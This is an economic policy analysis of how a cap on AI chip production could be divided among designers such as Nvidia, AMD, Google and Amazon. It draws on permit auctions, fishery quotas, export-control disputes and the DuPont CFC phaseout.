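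If Nvidia left some of its permits unused, world output could fall below the level governments had chosen, with the extra profit going to Nvidia. This is a serious problem because demand is probably least responsive to price in the first year of a cap. Regulators could prevent it by taking back permits that a designer hadn't matched with a foundry order by mid-year.

Such behaviour could be hard to detect from trading records because a large company's motive to buy fewer permits, which holds down their price, can offset its motive to buy more, which excludes rivals. In a simple model, Montero found that adding the product market left the amount of permit trading unchanged, even though permit and product prices were both above competitive levels. Regulators should watch for unused permits as well as unusual trades.

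Letting designers save permits for later years would give a large holder more power over the price. Montero describes a simulation in which one large company and many small ones use up a stock of saved permits. When the large company owned the whole stock, it held permits back, and the initial price was 55 percent above the competitive level. When it owned none and had to buy, it could lower the price by only about 4 percent, because sellers expected it to buy more later. Chip permits should probably expire after a year, with a few months' grace for late deliveries.

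### Auction rules that encourage honest bids

In a sealed uniform-price auction, each designer privately tells the regulator how many permits it would buy at each price. The regulator finds the price at which demand equals supply, and every winner pays it. Because the bids are secret, designers can't use them to signal to one another during the auction, and small bidders don't need to guess what larger ones will do.

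Nvidia still has a reason to bid low under uniform pricing, because raising the price to win one more permit would also raise what it pays for all the others. Montero explains that prices in such auctions can end up far below the competitive level even with many bidders. If resale is allowed, a large company may also do better by staying out of the auction and buying from the winners.

An auction with few bidders can raise little money. In 2000 Switzerland offered four licences for third-generation mobile networks, but only four bidders remained by the start of the auction, so each got a licence at the minimum price. The auction economist Paul Klemperer reports that Switzerland raised about €20 per inhabitant, compared with about €650 in Britain that year.

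A reserve price, below which the government won't sell, limits how far a large bidder can lower the price by bidding for fewer permits. In the example where Nvidia cut its bid from 50 permits to 25, suppose the government set a reserve price of 45. Nvidia could no longer push the price down to 38.25, so it would buy about 44 permits. But if the reserve were above 47, Nvidia would buy none and some of the permitted output would go unused. Regulators would have to estimate designers' costs to set a good reserve price, and should offer unsold permits again at a lower price.

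Montero proposed a more complete solution in which the regulator returns part of each bidder's payment. After the rebate, a company pays the value that the other bidders would have got from the permits it won. Bidding low no longer saves it money on the permits it still wins, so its best strategy is to bid what the permits are worth to it.

Montero tested the idea in a calculation for five plants on Chile's Biobío River. Total costs were $6.2 million a year, including $2.5 million for permits, compared with $11.7 million if every plant had to meet the same pollution standard. The rebates ranged from $38 for the smallest polluter to almost $578,000 for a large paper mill. In a chip auction, the largest rebate would probably go to Nvidia. Governments would find that hard to explain to the public, so a reserve price would be easier to defend, although it would be less precise.

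### Clam quotas and holding limits

A holding limit caps the share of quota that one company can control. Fishing shows what can happen without one. In 1990 the United States gave owners of clam boats off its Atlantic coast tradable shares of the yearly catch of surf clams and ocean quahogs, another kind of clam. The only limit on how much one owner could accumulate was ordinary antitrust law. McCay and Brandt, in *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights*, followed the results for a decade:

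| | At the start | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Active boats | 141 (1989) | 42 |
| Owners of active boats | 52 (1989) | 21 |
| Owners of quota | 57 (1990) | 51 |
| Surf clam quota held by the top three | 47.5% (1990) | 50.3% |
| Surf clam quota held by the top ten | 67.1% (1990) | 74.9% |

Fishing became concentrated much faster than ownership of the quota, because many people who gave up their boats kept their quota and leased it to others. The work moved to more efficient boats while the original owners kept the income, which is roughly what the independence property predicts. If chip quotas were tradable, AMD could stop making accelerators and earn part of its income by leasing its quota to Nvidia, though its customers would then lose an alternative supplier.

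The number of boats fell partly because the old rules had kept far too many in use. Those rules let each boat fish for only a few hours at a time, so owners who wanted to catch more had to run more boats. McCay and Brandt report that productivity averaged about 40 percent higher under tradable quotas than under the earlier rules, after adjusting for other influences. But the fleet shrank more slowly than simple theory implies. In 1999 there were still about twice as many boats as in one estimate of the cheapest possible fleet, partly because some owners wanted to keep relatives and neighbours employed.

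Adelaja, Menzo and McCay, in *Market Power, Industrial Organization and Tradeable Quotas*, found no monopoly power in the clam markets, even though the number of operators had fallen sharply. In *Peer Review Report*, a later review for the US fisheries service, Arnason still warned that companies could gain market power by accumulating quota. Market power is a greater concern with chips, because Nvidia alone has a larger share of output than the three largest clam quota holders had together.

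Regulators also had trouble seeing who controlled the clam quota, because owners often set up a separate company for each boat. GAO's *Individual Fishing Quotas* (2002), an audit for the US Senate, found that consolidation was about twice what official records showed and that one group controlled at least 27 percent of the surf clam quota. Leasing made control even harder to see. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026), a critical report on fishing quotas, cites a 2009 government study that found ownership of the quota only mildly concentrated but its use highly concentrated.

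A limit on any one company's share of chip permits should cover every permit the company owns, leases or otherwise controls. Governments should set the limit before trading starts. Spiegel and colleagues found that many fisheries introduced limits only after much of the consolidation had happened. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2019) was still considering how to prevent excessive shares in its clam fisheries almost thirty years after trading began.

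Other fisheries strictly limit how much quota one holder can have. In Alaska, the limit for halibut is 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the quota, depending on the area, according to GAO. A Pacific groundfish programme has a limit of 2.7 percent. A seafood company challenged that limit, arguing that it was lower than necessary to prevent market power, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2020 because regulators could also consider small boat owners and fishing communities.

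Limits this low would not suit AI chips, since even Google makes more than a fifth of the world's computing power. A limit of 65 percent would let Nvidia keep its historical share but stop it from buying its rivals' quota. A lower limit would promote competition more, but it would require Nvidia to cut its output by more than the cap alone would.

Trading under a 65 percent limit seems better than no trading, because it would let AMD sell permits in a bad year and buy more when it had a popular chip. Regulators should publish the price of every trade. Traders in the clam fishery never had to report their prices, so nobody could tell from public records whether large holders were influencing prices.

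### Giving some quota free and auctioning the rest

Governments could give most of the quota to designers according to past output and auction the rest. The table shows each designer's gain or loss in the worked example. It assumes an elasticity of 1, a 65 percent holding limit and a permit price of 42.1, the most that Google and Amazon would pay. Nvidia buys permits until it reaches its limit, and AMD uses its free permits but buys no others.

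| | All free | 10% auctioned | 50% auctioned | All auctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +195 | +3 | −764 | −1,723 |
| Google | −258 | −323 | −582 | −907 |
| Amazon | −149 | −163 | −222 | −296 |
| AMD | +27 | +13 | −42 | −110 |
| Auction revenue | 0 | 295 | 1,475 | 2,950 |

Governments could auction about 10 percent of the cap without Nvidia losing money. If they also reserved 5 percent for startups, that limit would fall to about 4.5 percent. Buying back permits hardly helps Nvidia, because it earns 5 on a permit it buys and 47.1 on one it gets free.

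AMD would earn slightly more by selling its free permits, at 42.1 each, than by using them to make chips, at 39.1 each. With 10 percent auctioned, selling all its free permits would raise its gain from 13 to 23. AMD would probably keep making accelerators anyway, to hold on to its customers and its chance of growing later.

Google and Amazon lose under every version, but governments could use the auction revenue to compensate them. Auctioning 10 percent of the cap would raise 295, about three-fifths of the two companies' combined loss of 486. If the elasticity were 0.5, governments could auction about 43 percent of the cap before Nvidia lost money. If designers also used all their permits, that auction would raise about 2,000, more than enough to cover Google and Amazon's combined loss of about 1,230. However, paying cash to two of the world's richest companies would be unpopular.

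A small auction could grow over time. If governments began by giving away the whole cap and moved 1 percent of the remaining free quota into the auction each year, Nvidia would start to lose money after the eleventh reduction. At 2 percent a year, it would start to lose money after the sixth. Newcomers could also buy these permits, but a startup whose chips sold for half the usual price would still be outbid unless it had a separate reserve.

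## Which designers would support or oppose a cap

In the worked example, a cap of 70 units would raise Nvidia's profit by 195 if governments gave the quota away according to past output, but cut it by 1,723 if they auctioned all of it. Nvidia couldn't sensibly support or oppose a cap before knowing which method they would choose.

The table shows how each way of dividing the cap would affect each designer, compared with having no cap. Every cell is an inference from the worked example and the companies' incentives, not a position a company has taken. "Own use" covers both counting a designer's own chips double and dividing the cap by ownership. "Reserves" means setting aside 8 percent of the cap for AMD and 5 percent for startups. In the auction, governments sell the whole cap and keep the money.

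| | Past output | Own use | Reserves | Auction | TSMC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Gain: keeps 65% at a higher price | Loss: quota goes to its customers | Slight gain: just above break-even | Loss: bids away most of its profit | Unclear: TSMC could take the extra profit |
| AMD | Unclear: gains on past sales, loses expected growth | Loss: uses few of its own chips | Gain: more than its past share | Loss: Nvidia can outbid it | Unclear: depends on TSMC's prices and forecasts |
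| Google | Loss: uses more chips than it makes | Unclear: gains only if own chips count double | Loss: also gives up quota | Loss: pays for permits it now does without | Loss: chips cost more |
| Amazon | Loss: buys many chips | Unclear: gains only if ownership counts | Loss: also gives up quota | Loss: pays for permits it now does without | Unclear: has been gaining capacity |
| Microsoft and Meta | Loss: buy nearly all their chips | Unclear: gain only if ownership counts and their chips are good enough | Loss: chips cost more | Loss: chips cost more | Loss: chips cost more |
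| Startups | Loss: no past output | Loss: own few chips | Gain: guaranteed quota | Loss: larger companies outbid them | Unclear: TSMC takes new customers but prefers proven ones |

No designer supports a full auction unless governments return some of the money it raises. Reserves have the most supporters, but they leave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta worse off.

### How chip companies responded to export limits

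The closest real evidence of how the companies would react to a cap is their response to limits on chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed quotas by country. About 20 allies would face no limit, while most other countries could each import up to 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 if their government made a deal with Washington, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips*.

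Nvidia opposed the plan at once. Its vice president for external affairs, Ned Finkle, said the rules would do nothing for American security and would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that foreign competitors would take the markets Americans had to give up.

Microsoft was calmer, and its president, Brad Smith, said it could "comply fully". Exemptions for trusted companies would have let Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep building large data centres abroad. But in a blog post that February, Smith asked the new Trump administration to remove the numerical limits, because customers in the restricted countries might turn to China. The administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

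The think tank ITIF noticed that country quotas would also have to be divided among designers. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* gives the example of a country with a quota of 25,000 GPUs, to which three American companies each apply to ship 10,000. Cutting all three requests equally would give each company about 8,300, while filling them in order of application would give the first two companies 10,000 each and the third 5,000. The proposed rule didn't settle which method to use.

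ITIF also named Cerebras, Tenstorrent, Groq and d-Matrix among the American companies that would need foreign markets. Cerebras had an especially strong reason to worry because 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2024 came from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which wasn't on the list of exempt countries.

AMD's public position has been close to Nvidia's. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that she understood the security reasons for export controls, but that other countries would adopt foreign technology if they couldn't get American chips.

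The cloud companies and Nvidia split more clearly over the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. The act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the act and that Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff it did too. Congress left the act out of the final bill. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, welcomed the decision and called the act even more harmful to the United States than the country quotas.

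Amazon and Microsoft buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so a rule that put them ahead of Chinese buyers would have helped them at Nvidia's expense. Their support for the act fits the table, where the cloud companies do best when quota goes to the chips' users. They might still oppose a cut in total chip output, since the act wouldn't have reduced world output.

### A limit that Nvidia and AMD would share

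In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences to sell chips to China, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. For each chip model, a company may send China at most half as much computing power as it sends to American customers. This is a kind of quota for each designer that grows with its US sales.

Bloomberg later reported that officials were considering a further limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese customer, with Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X counting towards the same total. The customer would decide how to divide its quota between the two designers, and each MI325X it bought would leave it able to buy one fewer H200.

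The effect would resemble that of Japan's car quotas, because the limit counts chips rather than computing power. AMD's MI325X has about a third more rated computing power than Nvidia's H200, and 256 gigabytes of memory instead of 141. A customer at its limit could therefore get more from AMD's chip if its software ran well on it. AMD would have more reason than Nvidia to like the plan, although both would prefer unlimited sales.

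Nvidia and AMD had already accepted unusual terms for selling to China. In August 2025 they agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there. Nvidia also publicly welcomed President Trump's decision that December to allow H200 sales to approved customers in return for 25 percent. Even these terms were better than the complete ban on those sales that the companies had been facing. If a cap seemed certain but its terms were still open, designers might bargain over them in the same way.

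### What the companies said about slowing AI

In 2026 the debate moved from exports to the pace of AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing down. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

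Nvidia, the largest chip seller, disagreed. In August its CEO, Jensen Huang, said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a month later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He wanted AI developed "as fast as we can" but said companies shouldn't release unsafe products (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He also suggested that AI companies' warnings about cyberattacks were also a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*).

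Meta's Mark Zuckerberg took Huang's side and argued that competition would make companies build safe models without a coordinated slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

AMD and Amazon spoke more cautiously. Responding to the appeals from Amodei and Altman, AMD's Su told reporters in Taipei that the industry could work together on safety while still innovating as fast as possible, according to Newtalk's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發* (2026), a Central News Agency report. She also promised a substantial increase in AMD's supply in 2027, according to Stan's *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply* (2026). A fixed cap would prevent that increase unless AMD's quota grew.

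Amazon wanted AI companies to test their models thoroughly and release them only when they were safe, but it did not support a slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). In October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, went further, saying on a podcast that the world had to build data centres because otherwise China would take the lead and set the rules (华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026)).

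Nvidia may have less influence over a cap for a while now that Huang has resigned, even if its interests stay the same. Colette Kress, its finance chief, is running the company while the board looks for a successor. On her first earnings call she promised "business as usual" and discipline in committing capital, according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026). The technology analyst Nick Patience describes Huang as Nvidia's main channel to Washington and Beijing, a role that a finance chief can't easily take over.

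None of these statements is about limiting chip production, and a slowdown in AI development could affect Nvidia very differently from a cap on chips. Suppose new rules on training made buyers want 30 percent fewer chips at the old price of 40. Nvidia would sell 45.5 units instead of 65, and its profit would fall by 585. Under a cap of 70 units divided in proportion to past output, Nvidia would sell the same 45.5 units, but for 57.1 each, and its profit would rise by 195. Huang's opposition to a slowdown is what one would expect from a company facing a fall in demand, but it is little evidence of how Nvidia would respond to a promise of 65 percent of a cap.

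Google fits the table worst. It both designs and uses chips, so it would lose from most divisions of the cap, yet Hassabis supports a slower pace. He may be more worried about the dangers than about the cost of chips. A slowdown that all the leading AI companies observed would also hurt Google less than a chip shortage, because during a slowdown it could still build data centres for its other products.

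### Why an industry might want limits on itself

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz reports that Sacks wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The term "regulatory capture" comes from a line of economic research that began with George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often seek regulation because it can do what they can't do themselves, such as keep out new competitors.

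Stigler also expected politics to change how an industry divided the benefits. Small companies have more influence over a government than over a market, so they tend to get larger quotas than their efficiency would justify. His example was the American limit on oil imports. In 1959 and 1960 the smallest refineries got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. If governments divided a chip cap this way, AMD and the startups would get larger shares than their past output suggests, and Nvidia would get a smaller one.

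James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) why companies prefer quotas to taxes that reduce output by the same amount. Companies pay a tax on each unit they sell. Free quotas limit their combined output as a cartel would, so the price rises and the companies keep the increase. In the worked example, a tax of 17.1 a unit would cut output to 70 units, the same as the cap. Nvidia would lose 585 from the tax but gain 195 from free quotas based on past output.

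Their argument works best for an industry in which competition has already removed most of the profit. When every seller cuts its output by a small percentage, the price rises by that percentage divided by the elasticity of demand. A seller with no other interest in the price then gains if

elasticity of demand × profit margin < 1

A company that earns nothing on its last unit always gains from a cap, because it loses nothing by not making that unit. AMD, with a margin of 55 percent, gains if the elasticity of demand is below 1.82, while Nvidia, with a margin of 75 percent, gains only if it is below 1.33. Nvidia therefore has less reason to want a cap than an ordinary manufacturer does, and Google and Amazon have even less because they use the chips they make.

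Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added that such limits usually need two kinds of supporter. Baptists wanted American states to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial interest in keeping the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day.

In the debate over slowing AI, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are the closest equivalent of the Baptists. A chip cap would also need a bootlegger, a supporter who profits from it. Nvidia could fill that role if it had a guaranteed share, but in 2026 it opposed even a voluntary slowdown. AI companies with long contracts for computing power could also gain, because a cap would make it harder for newcomers to catch up with them. This possibility makes Sacks's suspicion reasonable, but it isn't evidence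 about anyone's motive, because someone who sincerely feared AI would give the same advice.

### DuPont and the end of CFCs

DuPont is the best-known example of a company that came to support strict limits on its own product. In the 1980s it made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It had resisted regulation for more than a decade, but in September 1986 it said it would support an international limit. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 1998.

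The United States divided its part of the CFC limit by giving each producer free quotas based on its 1986 output. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the resulting shortage to bring producers between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion in extra profit by 2000. DuPont could also sell substitutes, which cost more and would have found few buyers while CFCs remained cheap.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that these opportunities shaped DuPont's strategy. Regulation would create a market for substitutes, and DuPont, with its large research budget, was well placed to win it. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the scientific assessments that made it hard for companies to deny the danger.

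The events of March 1988 favour Parson's account of the timing. On March 4, DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence didn't justify a quick end to CFC production. On March 15, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over much of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The profits to be made from quotas or substitutes hadn't changed in those three weeks. But the prospect of selling substitutes probably made the decision much easier, so the two explanations are compatible.

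DuPont also had a reason to want an international limit. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while many other countries had not, and a lawsuit was pushing the government towards more rules. A worldwide limit would apply to DuPont's foreign competitors too. Nvidia would have a similar reason to prefer a worldwide cap if the alternative were a cap on American companies alone.

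The comparison with Nvidia is otherwise weak. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year for DuPont, or 2 percent of its revenue, while data centres bring in 93 percent of Nvidia's. DuPont's customers would still need refrigerants after the phaseout, and DuPont could sell them new ones. Nvidia has no uncapped product that could replace its accelerators. The AIM Act's limits on HFCs are closer to DuPont's case, because Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported them and had newer refrigerants to sell.

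### Which division could win enough support

Governments that wanted a cap would need to decide which companies' support was worth a larger share of it. Dividing the cap in proportion to past output would win the support of Nvidia and perhaps AMD, but it would give Nvidia more than it needed to support the cap and leave every large cloud company worse off.

A different division could come close to satisfying the four largest American designers and the startups together. It relies on Google and Amazon passing part of their losses on to customers, as in the earlier examples, which would lower their break-even shares to 26 and 6 percent:

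| | Break-even share if it bears the whole loss | Share by past output | Share in a broad coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 65% | 59% |
| Google | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Startups | – | 0% | 5% |
| Others | – | 3% | 0% |

The broad division uses the entire cap, leaving nothing for China. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.9 instead of 1, the price would rise further and the four designers would need less quota, freeing about 3 percent of the cap, roughly China's share of past output. A larger Chinese quota would break the coalition unless demand responded even less to price.

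In this arrangement, the losses would move to Anthropic, OpenAI and other customers of Google and Amazon, while Microsoft and Meta would still pay more for Nvidia's chips. Amazon might not pass on the full increase. Jassy said in October that AI companies would pay very high premiums for power and chips, but that Amazon wouldn't squeeze out its older cloud customers to serve them (虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026)). If Amazon kept its prices low for those customers, it would bear more of the loss and need a larger quota.

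AMD would also object to 4 percent, because it expects to grow. Giving it 8 percent would mean taking 4 percentage points from another designer that was only just breaking even.

Dividing a cap broadly would remove companies' reasons to oppose it, but a company that only breaks even has no reason to campaign for it. Dividing it by past output would give Nvidia a reason to lobby for it. If voters were frightened enough to demand a cap, governments would only need to quiet the opposition, so the broad division would be better. Without that demand, governments might have to give Nvidia a larger share than it needs to break even, so that it would lobby for the cap.

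They could also try to pass a cap against Nvidia's wishes. A ceiling of 50 percent on any designer's share would benefit Google and AMD at Nvidia's expense. In a similar dispute over the GAIN AI Act, Amazon and Microsoft opposed Nvidia, and Nvidia's side won. Passing a cap looks harder than passing that act, because a cap would also leave Amazon, Microsoft and Meta worse off.

### Why designers would wait for a promise

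Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that people may reject a change that would benefit most of them, because none of them can be sure of benefiting. A cap with no agreed division would put chip designers in this position.

Suppose Nvidia thought governments were equally likely to divide the cap by past output, set a 50 percent ceiling, or auction half the cap. It would gain 195 in the first case and lose 300 or 764 in the others, an average loss of 290. Nvidia would then oppose the cap even though it would gain from one of the three outcomes. AMD would gain 27 or 86 or lose 42, an average gain of 24, so it could support a cap earlier, at least if it judged by past sales.

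Designers would also have a tactical reason to delay supporting a cap. If Nvidia announced its support first, governments would have less need to offer it a good share. A designer that strongly opposes the cap in public may therefore be bargaining for a larger share, and outsiders can't easily tell this from a settled refusal. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing the complete division of the cap before asking any company to endorse it.

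Designers would still value a promise only as far as they trusted it. American CFC producers received their free quotas in 1988, but Congress took back part of the benefit from 1990 with a tax of $1.37 a pound on the most common CFCs, partly to capture the extra profit that the quotas had created. Nvidia's lawyers would know this history. Even a 10 percent chance each year that governments would auction the whole cap would wipe out Nvidia's expected gain from a share based on past output.

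### How tighter caps and lost growth could outweigh a good share

The limit on CFCs also became much stricter than the one DuPont had first supported. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve production, in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 to end it in rich countries by 1996. Nvidia could fear that a cap on accelerators would tighten in the same way. If governments replaced the cap with a ban on new chips, Nvidia would lose its whole profit of 1,950 in the example, ten times what it gains from the cap. About a one-in-eleven chance of a ban would cancel the gain.

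Even a cap that never changed would become tighter in relation to demand. Suppose governments froze output at 100 units, gave Nvidia 65 percent and never touched its share. Without the freeze, sales would have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year at the old price and Nvidia would have kept its share of them. The table compares Nvidia's profit with what it would have earned in that case:

| Elasticity of demand | After one year | After two years |
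|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20% | +28% |
| 1.5 | −15% | −33% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, Nvidia's profit would still more than quadruple in two years, because the price would rise from 40 to 136. But its investors expected even more, and they would judge the cap against that expectation. With an elasticity of 1, the same freeze would be better for Nvidia than growth.

Jassy's comments suggest the higher figure could be more accurate in the long run. He thinks running AI models still costs about ten times too much for most companies to build AI into their existing software, and that nearly all of them will do so in five to seven years if the cost falls. Amazon sells cheaper chips, so he has a reason to say this. If he is right, though, much of future demand exists only at low prices, and a cap would prevent those sales.

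A designer that shares Jassy's view would oppose even a generous quota, unless it also expected to lose many of its customers to rivals.
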